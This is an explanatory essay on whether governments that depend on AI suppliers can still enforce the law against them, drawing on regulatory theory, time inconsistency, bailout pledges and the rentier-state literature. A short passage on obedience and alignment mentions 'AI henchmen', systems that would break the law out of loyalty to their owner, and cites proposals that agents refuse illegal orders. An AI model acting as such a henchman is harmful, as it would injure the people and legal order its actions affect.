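# Government dependence on AI companies and whether the law can still be enforced against them

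## What it means for a government to depend on the companies it regulates

Governments buy AI systems from a small number of companies against which they also have to enforce the law, and the two roles can conflict. Suppose a ministry of social affairs uses one company's AI model to read housing and disability benefit claims, check them against tax records and work out what each household should get. The ministry let most of its claims staff go some years ago. Investigators then find that the company has trained its next model on claimants' medical files, which the country's privacy law forbids. The state can punish the company in several ways, but some of them would stop the benefit payments.

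A government depends on a company it regulates when suddenly losing that company would do the government more harm than it is willing to bear, because no substitute is ready. Such a company is an indispensable firm. It can be a small supplier, if nobody else could do its job in time for next month's payments, whereas even a very large supplier may be quite easy to lose if a rival could take over within the week. The question is whether a government can still enforce its law against an indispensable firm.

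### The ladder of penalties

Enforcement covers everything a state does to make a company obey a law that already applies to it, from a telephone call to the company's closure. The criminologist Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, drew the penalties as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, because most enforcement activity happens there. Above it come a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, the suspension of a licence and, at the tip, its permanent loss. Braithwaite meant this as one example, and other industries need other rungs. For a company that supplies AI to the state, the ladder looks roughly like this:

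| Penalty | What happens to the company | What happens to the benefit payments |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | An official tells it to change its conduct | Nothing |
| Fine | It pays money to the state | Nothing, though the next contract may cost more |
| Injunction | A court orders it to do something or to stop | Little if it must delete the medical files, a great deal if it must withdraw the model |
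| Prosecution | A criminal court tries the company or its managers | Nothing directly, though lenders and other customers may leave |
| Debarment | It can receive no government contracts for a set period | The ministry needs another supplier before the current contract ends |
| Loss of licence | It can no longer sell the service in the country | They stop, unless a substitute is ready |
| Receivership | An officer whom a court or authority appoints runs it in place of its managers | They continue if the engineers stay and the officer can run the system |
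| Break-up | It has to sell or split off parts of its business | They continue under a new owner, with some risk during the handover |

The company bears nearly all of the harm from the milder penalties. From debarment upward, the ministry is harmed too. If the company loses its licence, the ministry may well suffer more than the company, since the company has customers in other countries and the claimants have no other source of rent money. Receivership and break-up are a partial exception, because they are very harsh on managers and owners but may spare the ministry if someone else can run the service.

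Braithwaite described the underlying problem around 1990, with broadcasters in mind. Some agencies have only one effective power, such as taking a television station off the air, which is so drastic that they can use it only against the most extraordinary offences. Companies know this, so they feel little pressure to cooperate when the agency demands it. Braithwaite's remedy was to add milder penalties that increase in severity, so that the regulator always has a next step it is prepared to take.

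More enforcement options help the benefit ministry only up to a point, because the milder ones depend on the threat of harsher ones. A company that ignores a warning expects a fine, and a company that refuses to pay the fine expects something worse. Braithwaite argued that persuasion works less well once the harshest options are gone. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, added that the tougher the penalties an agency can impose, the less often it will have to use them. If they are right, dependence that makes the harshest options unusable also weakens the milder ones. The state could still fine the company for using the medical files, but if no harsher penalty could follow, the company could treat the fine as the price of the data.

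The reasoning is plausible, though Braithwaite had little evidence for it. A study of 96 Australian regulators had found a group that never, or hardly ever, used their enormous powers. The Reserve Bank, for instance, could take over banks, and the oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig. Braithwaite wondered whether such powers made quiet persuasion work, but conceded that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. The fact that a power goes unused does not show whether companies obey because they fear it or break the rules because they doubt it will be used. Braithwaite also drew on a model by John Scholz, in which the regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then retaliates, then forgives once the firm complies again. As Braithwaite pointed out, the model assumes that regulator and firm are equally powerful. That assumption is doubtful when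 the firm is indispensable.

AI companies already face a ladder of this kind in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had powers to enforce the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, against providers of the most advanced models. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. If those fall short, it can request information or access to a model for testing, require the company to reduce a risk, impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, it can also make a company's own promises to reduce a risk binding and close the matter. None of these measures would put a company under new management. The harshest removes a product from the market, and a full recall would take the model away from European ministries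 as well as other users.

### Channels of dependence

A government can depend on AI companies for economic growth and high share prices, as well as for running its benefit system. Where spending on AI has pushed up investment and the stock market, bad news about a leading company can reduce both household savings and the government's popularity. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, an essay about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls a stock market crash "political poison for any incumbent". It adds that each large deal OpenAI signs with an American corporation or a foreign government gives another party a reason to plead for its survival. Because news of an investigation can be enough to lower share prices, even milder enforcement steps may harm the government.

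A government can also depend on the companies for tax revenue. The companies pay tax on profits, their employees on salaries and their shareholders on gains. If a company closed, a government that had built its spending plans on this money would feel the loss in its next budget rather than immediately.

In defence and public services, the dependence can be hard to see. In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) trace the American government's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The contractor Palantir has integrated Anthropic's technology into platforms used in connection with operations involving Iran, and Microsoft and Amazon offer Claude inside products that are common across federal agencies. An office may therefore rely on Anthropic without a contract with it. Goodwin and Salem also note that programmers use Claude to write software,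 and that nobody can reliably identify such code afterwards. This code matters less for enforcement than services that send each case to the model and wait for the answer. Finished code keeps running whatever happens to Anthropic, but those services would stop the day they lost access to the model.

In 2026, after a dispute over military uses, the American government gave its agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Goodwin and Salem take the long deadline as a sign that officials did not really believe the products were dangerous. The deadline could also be explained by lock-in, which is when a customer cannot change supplier without great cost or delay. The deadline alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

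The official who decides on a penalty seldom bears these consequences. In the benefit case, stopped payments would hurt the minister for social affairs but not the privacy regulator. The treasury and the army may also be hurt if they use the same model. All of them have reason to press the regulator for forbearance, which means choosing not to apply a penalty that the law allows.

### Rescuing a firm and punishing it

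In much of the public argument about the power of AI companies, people use a phrase from banking, "too big to fail", for a firm they expect the state to rescue because its collapse would harm the wider economy. The phrase tends to blur two decisions: whether to spend public funds on a company that has run out of money, and whether to punish a healthy company that has broken the law even though the punishment would damage the economy. A firm that prosecutors spare because a conviction would cause such damage is called "too big to jail".

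Politicians have spoken mainly about bailouts. After OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for the company, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no bailout. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, urged Congress to tell the whole industry the same. He fears that investors are borrowing heavily on the assumption that taxpayers will save them. Even if Congress made this promise and everybody believed it, the benefit ministry would be no freer to let its supplier lose its licence. It might even be less free, because the state would have promised not to pay to keep the company going if a heavy penalty bankrupted it.

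Leicht doubts that a bailout was ever likely, but the reasons only partly apply to punishment. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in a state that does not swing elections, so few politically important jobs would be lost if it failed, even if a penalty caused the failure. AI is unpopular, which makes a rescue hard to defend but would make it easy to justify a prosecution. Other firms could use the data centres, which would also soften the effect of a closure, but a new operator would need time to get a benefit system working on them. A government might consistently refuse both to save a company and to close it.

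The public sees more of a bailout than of forbearance. A bailout on the scale of 2008 takes a vote and a great deal of money, while forbearance may only require that an official not open a case. Schiff recalls that after 2008 the banks got their money and no executives faced criminal charges. The state could have rescued the banks without sparing the people who ran them.

Leicht thinks that OpenAI gains less from the prospect of a bailout than from the general impression that its failure would be unbearable, because that impression makes it harder for the government to withdraw support. A company that encourages this impression to keep government support also gains some protection from regulators, whether or not it intended to.

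### One firm or the whole industry

A government can need AI without needing any particular AI company, which was Sacks's position on OpenAI. If three suppliers could each run the benefit system at short notice, the government could close any one of them, and all three would know it. Dependence on the whole industry causes trouble earlier, when the government sets the rules. A government that depends on the industry's growth may hesitate to pass strict rules for every company, even if it could enforce them against any one. Braithwaite drew a separate pyramid for whole industries, in which a government moves from letting an industry regulate itself to detailed commands with automatic punishment.

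In practice, dependence on the industry may be hard to separate from dependence on a single firm. Leicht suspects that OpenAI could not fail without harming other companies, since its collapse would hurt its many business partners and weaken investors' faith in the rest of the industry. An agency that buys from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon may in effect have one supplier rather than three, because all three sell federal products that run on Claude. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railroad era could also leave fewer alternatives by letting the dominant firms absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first.

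Ayres and Braithwaite observe that large private buyers are often willing to subsidise a second supplier to preserve competition. A ministry could do the same to reduce its dependence on one supplier, but it would have to justify the cost even in years when nothing went wrong.

### Obedient AI and its owners

AI safety researchers have also reached this question through their work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. One possible target is plain obedience to whoever controls the system. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the first AI systems with general human-level ability will probably take orders, partly because the people in charge of such projects like power. Beren (2025), in *Do We Want Obedience Or Alignment*, explains that obedience is appealing because it leaves only the old problem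 of governing human beings, for which societies have laws and customs. Beren adds that these mostly work when the wrongdoer is much weaker than everybody else combined, but very rarely when one person holds unassailable power. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* also includes the concentration of power among the problems that would remain after a technical solution to alignment. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, use the term "AI henchmen" for systems that would break the law out of loyalty to the person they serve. They want a firm rule against henchmen in the most coercive parts of government, but for private owners they expect that law enforcement and civil suits after the event "can likely provide a significant guardrail". That holds only if the state can punish the owner. O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose designing AI agents in high-stakes settings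 to refuse illegal orders, which would help, though a government would still have to make the companies build them that way.

### Four views

There are four main views on how dependence affects enforcement. The most pessimistic is that threats of punishment stop working, because once a company has defied the government, the government would not want to carry out a punishment that also harms itself. A second view is that the companies depend on the government just as much, so both sides have reason to give way. A third is that the government can remove the owners and keep the services running, which would punish the people responsible without cutting off claimants. The fourth is that the government should own shares in the companies, which would give the public part of the profits and perhaps a say in how the managers behave.

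## The view that governments will not carry out their threats

The pessimistic view depends on the difference between what a government wants before a company breaks the law and what it wants afterwards. Before the benefit ministry's supplier misuses any medical files, the government wants it to believe that it would lose its licence for doing so. If the company believes this, it obeys and the payments continue. Once the company has misused the files, revoking its licence can no longer prevent the offence but will still stop the payments. A threat is credible if whoever makes it would still want to carry it out after being defied. Here the government may not want to, and the company can work that out before it decides whether to misuse the files.

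Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best policy when the time comes to carry it out.

### Why a sensible government backs down

Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the problem its standard form in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. One of their examples is a flood plain. The public would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is better off paying for dams and levees. People who expect the government to reason this way build on the plain, and the government then protects them. If they had believed the government would not build levees, they would not have built houses there, and the public would not have had to pay to protect them.

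Kydland and Prescott also put the argument into mathematics, using two periods. In the first, private people make a choice, x₁. In the second, the government sets a policy, π₂, and people make a further choice, x₂. The public's welfare, S, depends on all three. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as given and picks whatever π₂ is then best. A government that could fix π₂ at the start would also count this term:

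∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first factor is how much people's early choices respond to the policy they expect. The second is how much those choices affect the public, both directly and by influencing later choices. If x₁ is a company's decision to obey the law and π₂ is the penalty, the whole term represents deterrence. A government that decides each case as it arises ignores this term, because the offence has already happened.

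This can happen without foolish or corrupt officials. Kydland and Prescott stressed that their policymaker weighs the effect of each decision on the entire future. But no mechanism makes future policymakers consider how people's expectations of them affect decisions today. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result was surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict. The company also does not have to predict the government perfectly, because Kydland and Prescott's result requires only partial predictability.

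Kydland and Prescott's result changed an old debate about whether governments should bind themselves with rules. Before 1977, the case for rules looked weak, because a government free to choose its policy could always do whatever a good rule would have required (Fischer 1988). Kydland and Prescott showed that this freedom could itself do harm. In their main example, a government that chooses the best policy afresh each period ends up with too much inflation and no less unemployment. Similarly, a government that always spares its supplier gets more offences without avoiding any punishments, since it would never have had to carry out a threat that companies believed.

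### Companies that break the rules together

The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for a related pattern in socialist economies. State enterprises that lost money kept receiving subsidies, easy credit and tax concessions, so their managers had little reason to fear losses. The tax concessions are the closest parallel to law enforcement, because the rules applied to everyone on paper but an enterprise in trouble could bargain over what it owed. Its managers could gain more from good relations with the ministry than from cutting costs.

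Later economists asked how private banks would behave if they expected rescue. In a 2007 model by Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer, healthy banks can buy a bank that fails alone, so the regulator has no need to save it. When many banks fail at once, the survivors cannot afford to buy them all, and the regulator prefers to rescue some. Each bank therefore has a reason to take the same risks as its rivals, since it is more likely to be rescued if they fail together. This incentive is stronger for small banks, which the regulator would not rescue if they failed alone.

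In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch and Systemic Bailouts*, Farhi and Tirole reached a similar result for banks that finance long-term loans with short-term debt. They explain that the benefit of a rescue grows with the amount that banks have borrowed, while much of its cost is fixed. Intervention that may not be worthwhile for one reckless bank is therefore worthwhile when the whole industry is reckless, so recklessness is safer for each bank when the others are reckless too.

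These models deal with rescue, but the reasoning also applies to some kinds of law-breaking. A government with three possible suppliers for its benefit system can close one and use another. If all three have broken privacy law by training on medical files, the government will probably close none of them, because nobody would be left to make the payments. A company that sees its rivals breaking the law therefore has less reason to fear punishment if it does the same. A second supplier makes the threat of closure credible only if the government would not have to close that supplier for the same offence.

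### When the threat is credible

On this view, a threat to punish a company is credible if the benefit to the government of punishing it after the offence (B) is at least as large as the loss that the punishment causes the government and the people it serves (L). In the simplest case, L is the monthly loss from going without the company's service multiplied by the number of months needed to replace it.

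Suppose the missing benefit payments cost the country $200 million a month, through evictions and emergency aid, for example, and a new supplier would need nine months to take over. L is then $1.8 billion. Suppose also that B, the value of ending the misuse of the files and limiting further harm to patients, is $1 billion. The threat is not credible, because carrying it out would leave the country $800 million worse off. If a second supplier is ready, the change takes only three months. L then falls to $0.6 billion and the threat becomes credible, although the offence and the law are the same. The country would break even if the change took five months.

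The government could also reduce L by giving notice. If it orders the company to leave in six months and the company keeps the service running until then, only three of the nine months pass without payments, and L is again $0.6 billion. But the government would be relying on good service from a company it had just dismissed, and the company would have six months to get the decision reversed.

One objection is that nobody knows B and L this precisely. The company may misjudge them, or the figures may understate the minister's anger. Even a doubtful threat can deter if the penalty is large enough. If misusing the files would earn the company $300 million and losing its licence would cost it $3 billion, it should obey if it thinks the chance of losing the licence is above 10%. The pessimistic view is therefore strongest where the company can be nearly certain that the government will give way.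 A supplier that understands its system better than the ministry does may also be better at estimating how long a replacement would take.

### Becoming harder to replace

A company that understands this comparison can try to change it. With a second supplier ready, switching takes three months and the threat is credible. If the company can extend that to six months, L rises to $1.2 billion and the threat is empty again. It might store claims in a format that only its own software can read, offer the ministry a low price while the experienced claims staff retire, or buy the second supplier. Misusing the files would earn it $300 million, so it could spend heavily on these measures and still profit.

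Some American politicians suspect that AI companies are already doing something like this. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote that OpenAI may be following "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself" with the government and the economy (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025). In a later letter to the company, Warren (2026) put its spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and noted that its partners owed much of the almost $100 billion that lenders had provided to build data centres for it. Leicht adds that AI companies have a motive unrelated to law enforcement, because investors are more willing to fund a company that they expect the government to save.

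None of this proves intent. A company that needs enormous computing power has ordinary reasons to sign very large contracts, and a ministry may let its old staff go because the new system works well. But L rises in either case, so a regulator who looks only for bad motives will miss much of the problem.

### Ways to make the threat credible

Economists have proposed several commitment devices, which are arrangements that make it impossible or expensive to back down later. One is reputation, since a government that deals with many companies may punish one to deter the others. Suppose that sparing the benefit supplier would lead three other companies to commit offences costing the public $300 million each. Preventing those offences would add $900 million to B, raising it to $1.9 billion, just above the L of $1.8 billion. With only one other company to deter, B would be $1.3 billion and the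 threat would remain empty. Having few suppliers in a market therefore weakens the threat in two ways, because replacing a supplier takes longer and fewer companies learn from the example.

Reputation also matters less to a minister who expects to leave office soon. The payments would stop now, while most of the improvement in other companies' behaviour would benefit a successor. Forbearance is also easy to hide, so the other companies may never find out that the government gave way.

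Governments can also hand the decision to someone with different priorities. Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that they fight inflation by appointing a central banker who dislikes it more than the public does. The equivalent here is an independent regulator whose only duty is to protect medical privacy. If the regulator gives no weight to the $1.8 billion, the threat is credible. But Rogoff recognised that such a central banker would do too little to protect employment when the economy suffered a shock. A privacy regulator might likewise close the supplier even when the harm to claimants outweighed anything the closure could achieve.

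Delegation works only while the government leaves the regulator alone. A cabinet that faces a loss of $1.8 billion can dismiss the regulator or ask parliament to suspend the penalty. The regulator's independence helps mainly by making such interference slow and public.

Automatic penalties would take the choice away from even the regulator. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can be absolute, such as "no flood relief, period", or can set out in advance different responses to different circumstances. A law could provide that any company convicted of training on medical files loses its licence, with no official able to waive the penalty. But someone still has to establish that the offence took place, and an official who can no longer waive the penalty may decline to investigate. The rule would also apply to companies that broke the law by accident. With no second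 supplier ready, each such case would leave the country $800 million worse off, and parliament would be under pressure to repeal the law after the first one.

Smaller penalties avoid much of this difficulty. For a fine, L is close to zero, so even a modest B is enough. A government that is also a customer can deduct the fine from its next payment to the company, so it can collect the money without threatening the harsher penalties that Braithwaite thought mild ones depend on. The company could retaliate by suspending the service, but it would lose the contract's income and give the government a stronger reason to replace it.

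A fine's deterrent effect depends on its size and the chance of detection. If misusing the files earns the company $300 million and investigators catch half of all offenders, the fine has to exceed $600 million to deter it. Fines may therefore be enough for many ordinary offences even when the threat of closure is not credible. They are weakest against an offence that brings in more than any fine the law allows, such as one that gives a company a lasting lead over its competitors.

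Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example most directly suggests that governments should act early. People build on the flood plain because no law forbids it, and stopping construction is much easier than refusing to protect families who have already moved in. Farhi and Tirole, similarly, would require banks to hold a minimum of liquid assets and have supervisors check the quality of those assets. In the benefit example, the law could require the ministry to show every year that it could replace its supplier within five months. The regulator could also punish the first small offences, while the ministry still has staff who remember how to process claims by hand.

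Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, proposes that antitrust authorities make companies unwind the ownership stakes that link them before a crash, so that one failure does not spread. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Because of such stakes, a penalty that ruined one company would also damage others.

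Early enforcement is difficult because B may also be small at the start. The first offences may involve few patients, and the evidence of harm may be thin. A government that acts anyway can seem to be attacking a promising industry over minor offences. If it waits for a serious offence, the staff who could have run the system without the company may have left by then. The duty to keep a replacement ready is therefore more attractive than early punishment, since it requires no offence or proof of harm.

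### OpenAI and the federal backstop

A promise not to rescue a company raises the same commitment problem. In an October 2025 interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the economist Tyler Cowen that when something gets big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", whether or not it is on paper. Altman expected AI to get that big, but did not want the government to write AI companies' insurance policies. He was predicting what governments do in a crisis, and the theory of time inconsistency leads to the same prediction.

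Friar went further in an interview on 5 November 2025 about paying for chips. She spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", and answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether this meant a federal backstop. Under a loan guarantee, the government repays the lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders charge less interest and lend more. Friar withdrew the word "backstop" the same day, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*. The next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He wrote in the same post, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail", as quoted by PC Gamer.

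Warren was not satisfied, because Altman had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI but not for the industry. Her letter listed OpenAI's earlier requests. In March 2025 it asked the White House science office for tax credits, loans and other support for companies that build AI infrastructure. In October it asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and suggested grants and loan guarantees for manufacturers.

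A government guarantee of a company's debts could weaken law enforcement even if nobody asked for leniency. Suppose the benefit ministry has its second supplier, so that L is $0.6 billion and B is $1 billion. If the treasury has also guaranteed $0.5 billion of the first supplier's debts, and losing the licence would bankrupt the company, L could rise to $1.1 billion. That is more than B, so the threat would be empty again, this time because carrying it out would leave the treasury to pay the guaranteed debts.

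Altman's denial could not have settled the matter, because whether a government saves or spares a company depends on what the government would otherwise lose, and a company's promise not to ask for help does not remove that loss. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, rejects the comparison with banks, arguing that nothing in the technology industry is too big to fail and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. This argument fits companies whose customers can easily go elsewhere, but it is less reassuring when a ministry would need nine months to replace a supplier.

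### The no-bailout pledges of 2026

In October 2026 the Democratic representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, with eleven colleagues, introduced a House resolution against rescuing AI companies. The resolution (Casar, 2026) names the main tools of past rescues, including capital injections, debt guarantees, the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund and emergency Federal Reserve loans under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. It calls for insolvent AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy instead, and for executives who broke the law to face civil and criminal penalties. Schiff's op-ed, which makes a similar pledge, appeared in November after a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia had shaken share prices. He planned to follow it with a Senate resolution, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

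These pledges rely almost entirely on reputation. AI Now Institute's *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail* recommended that Congress "message clearly" that no rescue would come, and the sponsors have done roughly that. Luckey (2026) reported in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* that the House measure is non-binding. Manríquez (2026) adds in *‘Let Them Fail’* that it would change no law and that its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

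The pledges also come from people who might not make the decision. Manríquez explains that the Federal Reserve's board can make emergency loans with the treasury secretary's approval, and the treasury secretary can use the Exchange Stabilization Fund with the president's approval. Neither step needs a new vote in Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 already forbids emergency lending to rescue a single failing firm, but the Federal Reserve can still lend through programmes open to many firms, as it did in 2020. That exception fits the models of Acharya and Yorulmazer and of Farhi and Tirole rather well, because companies that get into trouble together may receive help that the law denies to a company in trouble alone.

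Recent history gives investors some reason to doubt such promises. By Schiff's own account, both parties reluctantly approved the bank rescue in the middle of the 2008 crisis. In 2023 the government protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, though not its shareholders. The Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises the executive branch, says this was almost certainly the fastest major federal bailout ever and that Sacks, who later ruled out a bailout of AI, pressed for it. His two positions do not necessarily show bad faith, since the losses in 2023 were immediate and an AI crash was still hypothetical when he made the promise.

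A pledge not to rescue AI companies can also be easier to keep if people believe it. Lenders who expect no rescue lend less to the companies, so a crash does less damage, but if lenders doubt the pledge, they keep lending, and the eventual damage may be so great that Congress approves a rescue. Reducing risk and debt before a crisis, as Schiff urges regulators to do, could therefore help the government keep its pledge more than repeating it would.

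The House resolution's sponsors also want stronger unemployment insurance, support for state and local services, and spending that begins automatically in a downturn, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). If Congress enacted these measures, letting AI companies fail would hurt fewer people, and politicians would be under less pressure to save the companies. The resolution provides no money for these measures.

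### What would bind a government

Congress would have to pass a law to bind the officials who could arrange a rescue. The law could prohibit them from using section 13(3) and the Exchange Stabilization Fund for AI companies, including through programmes open to a whole industry. Manríquez thinks such limits have become a serious possibility since the Democrats won both houses in November 2026. The law would prevent a few officials from agreeing a rescue over a weekend, but Congress could repeal it in a crisis, under the same pressure as in 2008. The prohibition would be hardest to keep for banks and pension funds that have lent to AI companies, because their failure would hurt people who had nothing to do with AI.

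Another approach would allow the rescue but ensure that owners gained nothing from it. New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposed law, would automatically turn a failed company of systemic importance into a public utility and pay for the conversion with levies on the industry. This resembles resolution, which lets an authority keep a failing bank's vital functions running at the expense of its owners and creditors. The government would not have to promise to let an essential service collapse, the promise investors have most reason to doubt, but it would still have to resist pressure to compensate the owners.

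Neither law would help the benefit ministry, whose supplier is healthy. The resolution's provisions on executives come closest to the problem, but they concern companies that have already failed. A pledge to enforce the law against a healthy supplier would need different terms. The law could require the ministry to have a replacement ready within the break-even time and to deduct any fine from its next payment to the supplier. It could also require the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it spares a government supplier, so that leniency would at least do some damage to the government's reputation.

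## The view that states living on a few companies' revenue come to serve them

Closing the benefit ministry's supplier could also cost the treasury money, because the company pays tax. With a second supplier ready, the threat of closure was credible because the loss of $0.6 billion was smaller than the benefit of $1 billion. Suppose the company also pays $300 million a year in tax, and its customers move to a rival that books its profits abroad. If the treasury needs two years to make up the money, the loss rises to $1.2 billion and the threat is no longer credible. The second supplier protects the claimants, but it replaces the lost tax only if it pays tax in the same country.

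Some writers expect a government that depends on a few companies for tax revenue to spare those companies when they break the law, and also to govern for their benefit and lose interest in everyone else.

### From many taxpayers to a few

On this view, a state that depends on taxing wages collects more when its people earn more, which gives it a reason to pay for schools, roads and courts. It also has to bargain with its people, because it cannot easily collect from millions who refuse to cooperate. Historians have traced the demand for representation in early modern England and France to rulers' attempts to raise taxes.

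Suppose a few companies replace most workers with AI and earn most of the country's income. The state now gets nearly all its revenue from these companies, which can threaten to cut it off by closing or leaving. Educating citizens adds little to that revenue, and citizens who refuse to pay tax reduce it very little.

The state therefore needs its citizens less and the companies more, though either change can happen without the other. Whether a government can punish the companies depends on how much it needs them, but most research has looked at how governments funded this way treat their citizens.

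In a 1970 essay on Iran, the economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the modern idea of the rentier state, by which he meant a state that receives large payments from foreign people, companies or governments. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, most of the essay was about industrial development, but it ended with a short remark that such a government could grow without taxing its citizens, and could use the money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers shortened this to "no representation without taxation". One of them, Hazem Beblawi, added in 1987 that only a few people in a rentier state produce the wealth, while everyone else distributes or spends it. The term is also used more loosely for a state that lives mainly on income from a few sources, such as oil, and raises little by taxing its people's work.

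In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this idea to AI that can do most human jobs. They think such AI would be more like oil than like earlier machines, because it takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and states would control it, and whoever received the income would not need workers to produce more. They would see a warning sign if taxes on AI companies, and on the companies that use their systems, came to provide a share of government revenue like the one oil provides, which is about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies.

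*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that states have needed their citizens as soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, but AI could replace people in all three roles. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each ministry may automate its work only to save money or keep up with a rival country.

A government could try to keep its independence by taxing the remaining wages more heavily, but the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have shown that this has a limit. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give their formula for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP, the value of everything the country produces:

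(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and software, and ε measures how strongly taxable wages shrink as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income and about 18% when capital receives 80%. A government that now collects 20% of GDP could therefore seem safe for years before the limit fell below what it spends.

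### Fear of lost investment

Companies can have a similar hold over a government without paying it much tax. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained how in "The Market as Prison" (1982). A government can forbid a company to pollute a river but cannot order it to build a factory or hire more people, so it has to offer inducements. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Companies would hire fewer people or move abroad, even if none had threatened to, and because politicians expect this, no major party proposes it.

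Political scientists call this structural power. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman distinguish it from the influence companies gain by giving money to politicians (*Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power*, Duck of Minerva, 2016). In the benefit case, the supplier would not have to lobby the privacy regulator. The treasury might ask the regulator to be lenient, fearing that other AI companies would otherwise cancel their data centres.

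Companies sometimes use this power deliberately. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, a study of policymaking under President Obama, describes businesses that withheld investment while demanding policy changes. It argues that such pressure can affect how officials implement laws after they pass, when regulators decide whether to be lenient.

Critics of the theory found little evidence that structural power explains particular decisions. The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued that fear of lost investment can rule out some policies but does not determine which of the others a government chooses. Businesses also lose fights over tax. In Latin America, some have kept tax increases off the agenda and others have not. Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America* explains the difference partly by their ability to organise and lobby.

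Companies' power also depends on how easily they can leave. According to the political science site Good Authority, Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke used this to explain why the American bank bailout was considerably less generous to banks than the British one. American banks depended heavily on the American market, so unlike British banks, they could not plausibly threaten to leave.

### What oil did to governments

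Oil provides the best test of whether governments neglect their citizens once they no longer need their taxes. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, scored 113 countries from 0 to 10 for democracy between 1971 and 1997. Ross compared each country's oil exports, as a share of GDP, with its score five years later, allowing for its income, its earlier score, the size of its Muslim population and whether it was a long-standing OECD member. Relying on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a country's score by 1.5 points, and equal reliance on other minerals lowered it by 2.1 points. Exports of farm products had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and usually brings the state little money.

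The effect was much weaker in richer countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that discovers $10 billion of oil a year. Its democracy score fell by 0.93 points within five years if income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Large discoveries had no discernible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States. This weakens the case for applying the result to the countries where AI companies now pay most of their taxes.

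A larger problem, which Ross reports in a footnote, is that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself at other times. Countries with oil may differ from those without it in ways that no one has measured, such as their colonial history, and fixed effects can reduce the risk of mistaking those differences for the effect of oil.

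Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this objection in 2011, using fixed effects and data going back to 1800. They found no tendency for oil or minerals to make countries less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on these resources, they judged that 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected.

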